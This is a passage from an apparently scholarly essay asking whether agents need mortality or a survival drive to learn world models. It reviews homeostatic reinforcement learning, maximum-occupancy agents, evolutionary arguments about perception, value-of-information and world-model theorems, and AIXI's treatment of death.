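The agent therefore does best by keeping its future distances from the ideal small. Its rewards stop when it dies, but an agent that lived for ever at the same level of hunger would also get no reward, because its distance from the ideal would never change. So the formula makes dying exactly as bad as being stuck for ever at the edge of the survivable range. An immortal agent that could get stuck there would have the same incentives, so even impressive learning by these agents would not show that they needed to be mortal.

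The choice of reward does affect behaviour. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Yoshida and colleagues in which a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. That makes sense, because an agent rewarded for every meal has no reason to stop eating. But this comparison of two goals does not show which agent knew more about its surroundings.

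Scarcity may also encourage foresight. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents with several internal needs used planning strategies when resources were sparse. The researchers calculated the best behaviour for simple one-dimensional environments and used evolutionary algorithms to train networks for two-dimensional ones. One would expect this kind of foresight from an agent that needs a world model, but the result again concerns foraging behaviour.

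### Learning to learn, with and without a body

Horibe and Yoshida proposed their mortal agent without experiments. A year later, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tested part of the idea, whether a homeostatic agent with a recurrent network could learn to explore and adapt quickly.

The agent can rest or look for food in one of three places. Only one place has food at any time, and looking there succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The food has a 1 per cent chance of moving on each step. The agent uses 0.05 units of energy per step and gains 0.12 from a meal. It dies if its energy goes more than 1 unit above or below the ideal.

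With these numbers, simple habits are fatal. Starting from the ideal level, an agent that never eats dies in 20 steps. One that picks among the three places at random finds food on about 30 per cent of its steps and so takes in 0.036 units per step, which is less than it uses. An agent that has found the right place and never stops eating gains 0.058 units per step on average and dies of excess after about 17 steps. To last the full 2,000 steps, an agent has to rest at the right times and work out where the food has moved about 20 times.

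An agent that sensed only its energy did not survive long. Agents that also sensed their last action did better, and those that received their last four energy readings instead of one did better still. A conventional agent, which also received its latest reward as an input, learned more efficiently than any of these and quickly reached the 2,000-step limit. The results were averages over 20 runs.

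All of these agents could die, so mortality can't explain the differences between them. The one that failed had no direct record of which place it had just tried. The more successful agents must have kept some track of where the food was, which is a small amount of knowledge about the world. But Yoshida measured only how long the agents survived, and did not train one that had the same energy signal but could not die.

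Yoshida adapted this architecture from the networks of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), which learned from ordinary reward and had no body to maintain. One test in their *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* was the two-step task, which psychologists use to find out whether a person or animal is using a model. The learner chooses option A or option B. A usually leads to one room and B to another, but each occasionally leads to the other's room. One room is more likely to give a reward, and which room that is changes from time to time.

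Suppose a learner chooses A, ends up, by a rare accident, in the room B usually leads to, and gets a reward there. A learner that repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, but one that uses its knowledge of where the options lead will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to that room. The trained networks behaved like the second learner while their parameters were fixed, so the adjustment took place in their activity.

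This behaviour is consistent with a world model, but it is limited evidence of one, because a network could pass the test with a memorised rule such as "if B's room gives a reward, choose B". That rule contains a fact about where B leads, but a network that has it may not be able to predict much else. The same objection applies to the homeostatic agents, so their behaviour is no better evidence of a world model.

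### Avoiding death without a reward for survival

An agent can also learn to avoid death when its objective does not mention survival. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to go on doing as many different things as possible. They call this the Maximum Occupancy Principle. Their agent maximises

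$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right],$$

where $H(A\mid s_t)$ is the entropy, or variety, of its actions and $H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the variety of what happens next. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each counts.

A delivery robot with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ earns $\ln 4$, about 1.39, per step if it always has four corridors open to it and chooses among them at random. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless series of such choices is worth about 139. A wrecked robot can only stay where it is, so its value is zero. This difference is enough to make the robot avoid the unsafe staircase, though it gives the robot no reason to deliver parcels. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct", but in the terms used so far this is instrumental self-preservation,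 since the agent values staying alive only as a way to keep acting.

The Maximum Occupancy Principle resembles empowerment but leads to different behaviour. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks states with many options and may stay where it has the most. In a grid with rooms and food, it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food source. An agent that follows the Maximum Occupancy Principle also uses its options, so it travelled through all four rooms of a larger grid and returned for food when its energy ran low.

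Some of the comparison agents in these experiments had a survival drive in almost exactly Altman's sense, because they earned 1 for every step alive and 0 once dead. In one test, a simulated mouse shared a grid with a cat, a safe home and one food source. The mouse that sought variety lured the cat around an obstacle, clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, and then ran for the food. The mouse that earned points for being alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time and stayed closer to the food. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The survivor held the pole nearly upright, where it was safest, while the other agent swung it from side to side. With a simulated four-legged robot, the survivor hardly left its place for long periods. In the mouse and robot experiments, the researchers added enough randomness to the survivors' actions that both kinds of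 agent lived about equally long.

An agent that always takes the same safe route collects little data about anything else, so a strong drive to stay alive could make its world model worse. But the experiments don't test this directly. In the grids and the pole-balancing task, the researchers gave the agents the correct transition probabilities from the start, so there was no world model to learn. The four-legged robot did have to learn, but its method doesn't build an explicit model.

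Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, come a step closer by hiding part of the world from the agent. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source has a 20 per cent chance of becoming empty, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can see whether a source is full only when it is there. After it leaves a full source, its confidence that the food is still there falls from 100 per cent to 80, then to 68, then to about 61, and approaches 50. The agent reasons sensibly about food it can't see, but it does so with a model that the researchers supplied, so it doesn't have to learn the 20 per cent figures.

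They compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory that agents act to reach preferred states and to reduce their uncertainty. In this experiment, the agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. A parameter, $d$, determined how strictly it followed its best plan. As the researchers raised $d$ from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer, which they attributed to its giving up exploration. The entropy of its visits to different squares fell from 2.7 to 0.7, which is like going from an even spread over 15 squares to an even spread over two.

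The agent that sought variety managed the trade-off better. At a setting of $d$ where the two agents had similar lifespans, it travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, against 3.8 for the active inference agent. The variety-seeking agent explored when it had plenty of energy and headed for food when its energy fell to about half of the maximum. The environment may partly explain the difference, because everything uncertain was at the food sources and an agent acting to reduce its uncertainty gained little by going elsewhere. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in richer surroundings.

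These experiments show that agents with bodies to maintain can forage, explore and adapt, and that a survival drive can also make them stick to safe routines. The main question remains open because none of the experiments compares the world models that mortal and immortal agents learn. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train two sets of agents with the same energy signal, let one set die for good and revive the other, and then test how well each predicts the effects of unfamiliar actions. They would have to decide how to treat the extra data that the revived agents collect, because extra data is one of the main advantages of not dying.

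### Does natural selection favour accurate perception?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, and Chetan Prakash, a mathematician, argue that natural selection favours perceptions that track payoff, and that these usually differ from perceptions that track the truth. Many people assume instead that selection favoured accurate perception, because an animal that sees a cliff where there is none, or misses a real one, will presumably leave fewer descendants.

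For example, suppose an animal is harmed by both too little and too much salt. Each patch of ground contains one to six spoonfuls, with each amount equally likely. The animal can see a patch only as red or green.

| Spoonfuls of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the animal | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Animal that sees quantity | red | red | red | green | green | green |
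| Animal that sees payoff | red | red | green | green | red | red |

Each animal finds two patches and has to choose one. For the animal that sees quantity, red means "less salt" and green means "more salt", which is accurate. But red and green patches both have an average benefit of $(0+2+6)/3$, about 2.67, so the colours don't help it choose, and its average benefit is also about 2.67.

For the animal that sees payoff, a green patch is always worth 6 and a red one is worth 1 on average. It will find at least one green patch five times out of nine, so its average benefit is

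$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 6+\tfrac{4}{9}\times 1 \approx 3.78 .$$

It can't tell a patch with almost no salt from one with far too much, but it will have more offspring, so its kind will replace the other over the generations.

Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) prove a general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two strategies for acting on an uncertain signal. The "truth" strategy works out which state of the world is most likely, given the signal, and acts on the payoff of that state. The "fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff over all the states that could have produced the signal. If an organism has $n$ possible perceptions, and the payoffs and the probabilities of world states are drawn at random from all the possible ones, the chance that fitness-only strictly beats truth is at least

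$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}.$$

This is 78 per cent with 10 possible perceptions and 98 per cent with 101. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use files without resembling what is inside the machine.

The mathematics is correct, but the result is less informative about world models than it seems, because the truth strategy discards information. Suppose a bent stair has a 60 per cent chance of being sound and is otherwise broken. An agent using the truth strategy treats the stair as sound and steps on it. An agent with a good world model would also consider the 40 per cent chance of a fall and how harmful a fall would be. It would then make the same choice as the fitness-only strategy, which is calculated from the same probabilities. So the theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is a bad idea, but not that knowing less is better than knowing more.

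The salt example has a similar weakness. An animal that could see six colours, one for each amount of salt, would average 4.0 and beat the two-colour animal that sees payoff, although an animal that sees payoff could match it with only three colours, one for each level of benefit. The theorem also gives equal weight to every conceivable payoff function, including ones where three spoonfuls are nourishing, four are deadly and five are nourishing again. Payoffs in nature are probably smoother than that, and where more of something is always better, seeing the payoff is much the same as seeing the quantity.

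### Several goals at once

The salt in the example also has only one use. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) think this is the main flaw in such models. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, they point out that a person may treat a stick as firewood in one situation and as a weapon in another. The stick doesn't look different when the person's goal changes, so the same perception has to serve both goals.

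Suppose that the animals in the example start to trade salt as well as eat it, and that more is always better for trading. The animal that sees payoff can't use colour to judge a patch's value for trading. Its green patches contain three or four spoonfuls and its red ones contain one, two, five or six, so both colours average 3.5. The animal that sees quantity can pick a green patch when there is one, and averages 4.25 spoonfuls.

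An animal with a third colour could see one or two spoonfuls as red, three or four as green, and five or six as blue. When it wants to eat, it prefers green and averages 3.78, the same as the animal that saw only payoff. When it wants to trade, it prefers blue, then green, and averages about 4.39 spoonfuls. The colours that serve both purposes sort the patches by the actual amount of salt they contain.

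Berke and colleagues found the same tendency in evolutionary simulations. As they increased the number of independent goals, the difference between the fittest perceptual systems and accurate ones disappeared. Selection was always based only on the simulated organisms' success, so the greater variety of goals made perception more accurate.

The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If an animal could switch to a different set of colours for each task, every set could be as misleading as Hoffman suggests. The goals also have to be independent, because ten goals that all reward the same thing amount to one. Both studies concern how organisms perceive the present, whereas a world model also has to predict what will happen next. But the same reasoning should apply to prediction, since a prediction used for many purposes is less likely to be wrong in a way that happens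 to suit one of them.

### Learning in pursuit of a goal

Evolution works by selection over many generations. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, instead study what a single agent learns during its life and measure how accurate its model becomes. Their agent is a simulated bacterium that looks for food by following a chemical trail. It can keep swimming in the same direction or tumble and set off in a random new one, and it has to learn how these actions affect whether the chemical's concentration rises or falls.

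The study compared bacteria that acted only to reach their goal, bacteria that acted only to gain information, and bacteria that did both. The first kind learned about the parts of the environment relevant to their goal, but they were prone to what the paper calls a bad bootstrap, in which an agent settles too early on a poor model and then acts in ways that never correct it. For example, a delivery robot that slips once in a corridor might conclude that corridors are dangerous and avoid them, so it would never collect the data that could correct its model.

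Bacteria that sought only information learned more accurate and complete models, but used their data less efficiently, because much of what they learned didn't help them find food. Those that combined the two aims learned simpler models that were biased towards their own needs but still supported good behaviour. The paper argues that these models worked well partly because of their inaccuracies, since the agent didn't waste effort on details that didn't affect what it should do.

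This gives the mortality argument some support. An agent that prefers particular outcomes learns what it needs from less data, and staying alive could be one such outcome. But the bacterium's goal was to follow rising concentrations of a chemical, not to survive, and another goal might have focused its learning just as well. The most accurate models came from agents that had no preferred outcomes and only sought information.

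Pressure to survive can therefore help an agent learn, mostly by directing its attention to what it must get right to survive. But it favours whatever helps the agent survive, and if the agent can survive in a narrow way, that may be a handful of safe routines or a pair of misleading colours. Having varied goals seems to improve accuracy more, and Richens and colleagues have proved a theorem linking success at varied goals to having a world model. Animals may well have got that variety from having to survive, since the same creature must find food and water, keep warm and escape from predators, but an engineer can simply give a machine many different tasks.

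## What reason to learn remains if an agent does not care whether it survives?

A delivery robot that doesn't care whether it survives still has a reason to find out about the staircase before it chooses a route, because a fall would keep it from delivering the parcel. Decision theorists measure how strong such a reason is by the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses.

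The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number, the utility, to each outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Let $U(a)$ be the utility that results from action $a$, and let $x$ stand for whatever the agent might find out. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x].$$

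The left side is the expected utility of learning $x$ before choosing an action, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without learning it. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has learned $x$ can always ignore it. The left side is larger if some possible finding would make a different action better. The proof works for any utility function, whatever weight it gives to survival, including none.

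### The staircase with numbers

Suppose a parcel delivered by the stairs is worth 1, and a parcel delivered by the corridor is worth 0.8 because it arrives later. The stairs are broken with probability 0.1, and a fall destroys both the robot and the parcel. A robot that places no value on survival would average $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ by the stairs and 0.8 by the corridor, so without more information it takes the stairs. If it knew beforehand whether the stairs were broken, it would take the corridor whenever they were and average $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$, so this knowledge is worth $0.98 - 0.9 = 0.08$.

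The second column below adds 0.5 to every outcome in which the robot survives.

| | No value on survival | Survival worth an extra 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, without knowing their state | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Corridor | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Best route once the robot knows | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Value of knowing | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Valuing survival can therefore decide whether a robot learns something. If the delay from inspecting the stairs reduces the value by 0.1, only the second robot inspects them. But the calculation is exactly the same if the extra 0.5 is instead the value of another parcel that the robot has to deliver tomorrow and that no other robot can deliver.

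A survival drive also adds only a limited incentive to learn. Once survival is worth more than 1, the robot takes the corridor even without an inspection. Inspecting the stairs can then gain it only a faster delivery when they are sound, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. A robot that valued survival at 1,000 would have no more reason to inspect the stairs than one that valued it at 1.

After the last delivery, a robot that places no value on survival gains nothing from knowing about the stairs. A robot that values survival may gain nothing either, because it can go home by the safe corridor whatever it learns. The two differ only if every route has some risk. Suppose the robot's battery is low and the corridor is so long that the robot has a 20 per cent chance of running flat on the way and ending up as scrap. For a robot that values survival at 0.5, the stairs are worth 0.45 and the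 corridor 0.40, and knowing the state of the stairs raises its average to 0.49. Inspecting the stairs is therefore worth 0.04 to that robot and nothing to the indifferent one.

So an agent has a reason to learn about any danger that could interfere with its goals, and valuing survival can add to that reason. The indifferent robot has no reason to learn things that matter only to its survival, such as a fault that will destroy it after its work is finished. If the robot has years of deliveries ahead, such things are probably a small part of the knowledge about staying intact, unless its design also makes it ignore the deliveries it would lose.

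In Good's theorem, an agent calculates the value of information with the model it already has. This is a limitation whether or not the agent cares about survival. A robot that is certain the stairs are sound will see no point in inspecting them, however much it values its parcels or its life. The theorem explains why an agent with a rough model would want a better one, but not how it got the rough model. It identifies what would be worth learning, but doesn't show whether an agent has learned it.

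### Working out a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from an agent's performance and work out what it must have learned. Their agent acts to achieve a goal, which in the simplest case is a state to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, such as reaching the office, then the lift, then the charger, and a goal's depth $n$ is the number of simple goals in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault.

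The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. If even the best agent could achieve a certain goal only 80 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem applies to an agent that meets this standard for every goal up to depth $n$. It makes no assumption about how engineers built or trained the agent, or about whether it values survival. For any such agent,

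$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

As before, $P$ is a transition probability and $\hat P$ is an estimate of it. Anyone can calculate $\hat P$ by giving the agent various goals and recording its first action each time.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than $k$ times in ten pushes. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press.

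The door will open at most six times with probability 0.35, and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A robot that wants the best chance of success therefore presses blue for every $k$ up to six and red from seven onwards. Someone who had never seen the door could watch which button the robot presses and, from the switch at seven out of ten, estimate the door's chance of opening at 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may sometimes choose the worse bet, but only when that bet has at least a 47 per cent chance of success, so its switch must still be close to seven.

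More pushes make the estimate more accurate. Each push adds two steps to the goal. For an event with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 with 25 pushes (depth 51) and 0.033 with 250 pushes (depth 501). Even an agent that fails often must encode a lot about its environment if it can handle very long goals. With $\delta = 0.9$ at depth 501, the error is still at most 0.1.

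The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If $P = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.021, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Many dangers are rare, and an agent can be good at moderately long tasks without having learned about them.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and made them more competent by giving them longer records. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

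Nothing in this environment could end an agent's existence, so the experiment is a small counterexample to the claim that an agent needs a survival drive to learn a useful world model. It provides little evidence about efficiency, because the agents did not have to collect their own data and the environment had only 20 states.

### Why one-step goals and single goals reveal less

The goals need some depth. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent can be optimal at next-step goals without a world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. If pushing the door works 90 per cent of the time and pulling works 50 per cent of the time, the robot should push. It should also push if the figures are 20 per cent and 10 per cent, so its choice does not reveal how likely either action is to work.

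Having only one goal also limits what an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment, even if that goal extends far into the future. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) works out how much someone who knows nothing about an environment would learn from seeing the best policy for a single reward. For a very broad class of rewards, this is exactly the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. An environment of that size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy reveals only a small part of it.

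This amount does not depend on which of those rewards the agent pursues. By this measure, an agent that only kept itself in working order would reveal no more about its environment than one that only delivered parcels. The calculation is weak here because it starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, which gives almost no weight to environments with a strictly terminal state. The result still fits the evolutionary simulations in which perception became more accurate as organisms had more independent goals.

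### Random choices, hidden states and changed surroundings

The original theorem covers agents that can observe everything relevant and always respond the same way to the same history and goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For agents that sometimes choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would succeed half the time, because one of the two bets must come true. It would therefore succeed at least half as often as the best robot without knowing anything about the door. When the failure rate is below one half, the agent's choices again determine a model, but a less accurate one. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new error bound is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

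Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Instead of betting on any number of openings, the robot can choose between making the door open several times in a row and having it stay shut several times in a row. This partly answers the objection that the original goals are too strange for us to learn much about real agents from them.

The result for hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. The proof sets no time limit, so the agent can achieve its goal by pressing a button and then wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only has to know which bet is better, not where it is. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition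 probabilities. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well on average instead of at every goal. His argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's expected result. Suppose the average shortfall, measured as a share of the best possible result, is 0.075. If the two bets have an 80 and a 20 per cent chance of success, the agent can choose the wrong one at most 10 per cent of the time. If the chances are 55 and 45 per cent, it could be wrong about 41 per cent of the time, because the wrong bet is almost as likely to succeed. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent keeps track of distinctions its goals never test. The robot that has delivered its last parcel is an example, since nothing it still has to do depends on the state of the stairs.

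The mortality argument also claims that the agent's model has to be causal, which requires more than a transition function. Suppose a warning light comes on at the moment ice forms on the stairs. A robot can predict from the transition function that the light and ice will appear together, but it can't tell whether the ice switches on the light, the light causes the ice, or a cold night causes both. It can deliver parcels in the same building without knowing. But if an electrician removes the bulb, a robot that takes the absence of the light to mean the absence of ice will slip.

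Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it continues to do well across a large set of changes in its surroundings. For optimal agents, this model converges to the true causal model. In this theorem, the agent needs causal knowledge because its surroundings change. Wear and decay produce such changes, as Christov-Moore and colleagues emphasise, but so does sending a delivery robot to a new building every week.

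The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, seems to give the mortality argument more support. It is usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". An agent that keeps its own energy or temperature within range is a regulator, so one might conclude that homeostasis alone guarantees a world model.

Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less. On their reading, it proves, under several strong assumptions, that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance. In the theorem, "model" means this policy. But a constant policy, which prescribes the same action in every state, is also deterministic. A robot that recharges once an hour, whatever happens, may keep its battery within range for years without being able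 to predict anything. Nayebi connects this weakness to one-step goals, since constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once an agent has to coordinate several steps.

### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently competent agent contains a world model, but they don't explain how an agent becomes competent. Someone who believes the mortality argument could accept the proof and still argue that only agents whose survival is at stake become competent at so many long tasks.

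But that reply changes the argument, whose sixth premise was that only the drive to maintain itself would pressure an agent to learn a causal model of itself and the world. If a training procedure makes an agent increasingly good at many long goals, the agent's policy must come to contain a model, whether or not the agent values survival. The defender now has to show that no such procedure can work without mortality, which is a claim about training methods and needs evidence from training. The theorem neither proves nor disproves this claim, and it doesn't imply that the training would be easy. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent for a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

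The agent also "contains" a world model only in a weak sense. The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, so someone else can calculate them, but not that the agent uses them to plan. In principle, an enormous table with the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning its transition probabilities never change. A robot whose joints wear out violates this assumption unless the condition of the joints is counted as part of the state. But if nobody repairs the joints, the robot can never return to its earlier state, which conflicts with another of the theorem's assumptions. That second assumption matters even more when the change is fatal.

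### Why the proof does not cover a fatal step

The further assumption is that the environment is communicating, meaning that from every state, some sequence of actions can lead to every other state. This assumption is standard. Nayebi also makes it for fully observed environments, and explains that it ensures the agent can carry out the test goals wherever it starts. The assumption also excludes death, because a wrecked robot can't take any action that would make it work again.

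This matters because the same proof doesn't work for an environment with a few terminal states. To see why, we can replace the sticky door with a stair that gives way with probability $p$, and make a fall final. The robot now has to bet on whether it will fall at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in $n$ steps on the stair.

A robot can fall only once, and it can take $n$ steps only if the first $n-1$ are safe. So whenever $k$ is 1 or more, the robot should bet on "at most $k$" falls, regardless of the risk. It has a choice only when $k = 0$. It can then bet on no falls, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, or on a fall at the last step, which has probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$. No falls is more likely whenever $p$ is below one half.

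A robot that puts the risk of a fatal event at one in a million will therefore make exactly the same bets as one that puts it at 40 per cent, and the procedure would return an estimate of zero for both. More steps don't help, because the method depends on counting how often something happens, and a fatal event happens at most once. The proof in Cifuentes for hidden states fails even more plainly, since an agent that wanders at random in a building with a deadly staircase will eventually be killed and stop exploring.

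A simulator can remove the problem by putting the robot back at the start after every fall. If the goal continues across these resets, there is a way back from every state, so the environment is communicating and the theorem applies to the stair as well as the door. An agent can then be required to know about a danger that would be deadly outside the simulator, even though nothing inside it is deadly to the agent. Zhu points out that cheap, easily reset interactions may not be available outside simulators.

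An agent indifferent to its survival could still know about fatal steps, even though this method of proof fails to show it. A different goal could reveal what the robot knows about the stair through choices it makes before stepping on it. Suppose the robot must either get past the stair safely or make the sticky door open at least $k$ times in ten pushes. The door will open at least six times with probability 0.85 and at least five times with probability 0.95. If a fully competent robot chooses the stair when the alternative is at least six openings, but the door when the alternative is at least five, its chance of getting past the stair must lie between 0.85 and 0.95.

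Decision theorists have long measured people's beliefs by offering them a choice between an uncertain event and a lottery with known odds. The robot's goal doesn't mention survival, yet the robot can't make this kind of choice well without an accurate idea of how dangerous the stair is. But this doesn't explain how it could have learned about a fatal risk, which it can't have done by repeatedly falling.

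*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a general theorem of this kind. Its agents must act in several versions of an environment without being told which one they are in, so anything they know about the version has to be in their memory. The theorem uses goals that test only the next step, so it doesn't require the agent to visit a state repeatedly. The setup also doesn't require a way back from every state. If an agent's memory is good enough to predict the value of each such goal to within $\varepsilon$, it is also good enough to calculate the probabilities of the next state, with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$ plus a term that depends on how well the goals cover the possible outcomes.

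In principle, one of these goals could concern a fatal step, but then the theorem would assume most of what it is meant to prove. To predict the value of the goal "be in one piece after the next step", the agent must already predict whether the next step will destroy it. The result doesn't show that an agent needs such predictions to be good at ordinary tasks, which it would have to show to count against the mortality argument.

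### When there is only one attempt

Richens and colleagues exclude death from their environments, but they suggest that the risk of death may have led animals to develop world models by forcing them to succeed at the first attempt. Other researchers have traced human reasoning and imagination to particular difficulties our ancestors faced, such as uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives. The theorem suggests that no special difficulty was necessary, because the tasks in the proof are simple choices about where to go.

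One can reconcile the appeal to death with the theorem, which doesn't apply to environments in which the agent can die, by placing the cause of death outside the environment that the theorem describes. A mouse that takes a wrong turn on the way to its burrow can retrace its steps, so the paths are reversible. But an owl may catch it before it gets back. The owl kills mice that don't already know what they need to about the paths, without changing what they need to know.

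On this interpretation, death acts as survival pressure, not as a survival drive. The owl has the same effect whether or not the mouse values its life, and other pressures could replace the owl. For example, a robot must also succeed at the first attempt if the customer will cancel the contract after one lost parcel. The pressure comes from facing many unfamiliar tasks with only one attempt at each.

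But needing to succeed at the first attempt doesn't make the animal able to. It can't practise, so its knowledge has to come from inherited tendencies, play, watching others or similar but safer tasks.

An experiment by Yamin and colleagues shows what happens when no such source exists. In their simulated environment, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal determines whether it should go up or down. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Nothing in the corridor indicates which version the agent is in.

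The researchers trained several kinds of agent and tried to work out from each agent's internal activity which version it was in. When the agents first reached the fork, the accuracy was 48 per cent, no better than guessing. After an agent had entered one arm and returned, the accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent for agents with memory, but stayed at 50 per cent for an agent without it. The agents that had to work out the version from memory reached the correct end in 75 to 88 per cent of trials. The agent with neither memory nor information about the version did so in only 19 per cent, less often than if it had picked an arm at random and stuck to it.

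The agents could learn which version they were in because they could turn back after a wrong move, with a penalty of only 0.01 per step. If the first step into the wrong arm had killed them, about half would have died, and a survival drive would not have saved any of them. They could have avoided this only by getting evidence before the fork, such as by trying the controls somewhere safe or using a record of what had happened to earlier agents.

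## What does an ideal learner make of its own death?

An agent that dies at the fork can't learn from its death, however intelligent it is. Intelligence might still help an agent foresee its death, or lead it to misjudge the risk systematically. AI theorists can study these possibilities with AIXI, a mathematical definition of a learner with no limits on memory or computing power.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its starting weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. At every step, AIXI acts and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It then shifts weight towards the environments that gave this percept a higher probability, and chooses the next action with the highest expected total reward under the new weights. No computer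 could carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is only a theoretical standard.

AIXI raises or lowers the weight of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the percept, regardless of whether the reward in that percept was high or low. An aversion to death could thus change AIXI's world model only by changing its actions, and therefore the data it collects.

### Death as missing probability

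Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI therefore has to keep hypotheses whose predicted probabilities add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

$$L = 1-\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a).$$

Here $\xi(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability of percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$ under AIXI's weighted hypotheses. If a clear corridor has probability 0.7, a blocked one 0.2 and every other percept zero, the remaining 0.1 is the estimated chance of death. Death means that the agent receives no further percepts. It also stops acting, because it chooses each action in response to its latest percept.

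Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. A designer doesn't have to choose this value, because the agent only adds up the rewards it expects to receive.

The zero has an odd consequence. Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but here the constant is not added to the value of death. Suppose a robot can either run for 100 more steps or destroy itself now:

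| Reward per step of life | Run for 100 more steps | Die now |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +10 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 0 |

The first robot keeps running and the second destroys itself, although the only difference is that the second robot's rewards are 0.2 lower. If the reward for being dead were also 0.2 lower per step, death would be worth −20 over the same period, and both robots would keep running.

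Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment exactly from the start. If its rewards can't be negative, it never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Both versions know the same facts about what would kill them, so their different behavior doesn't come from their world models.

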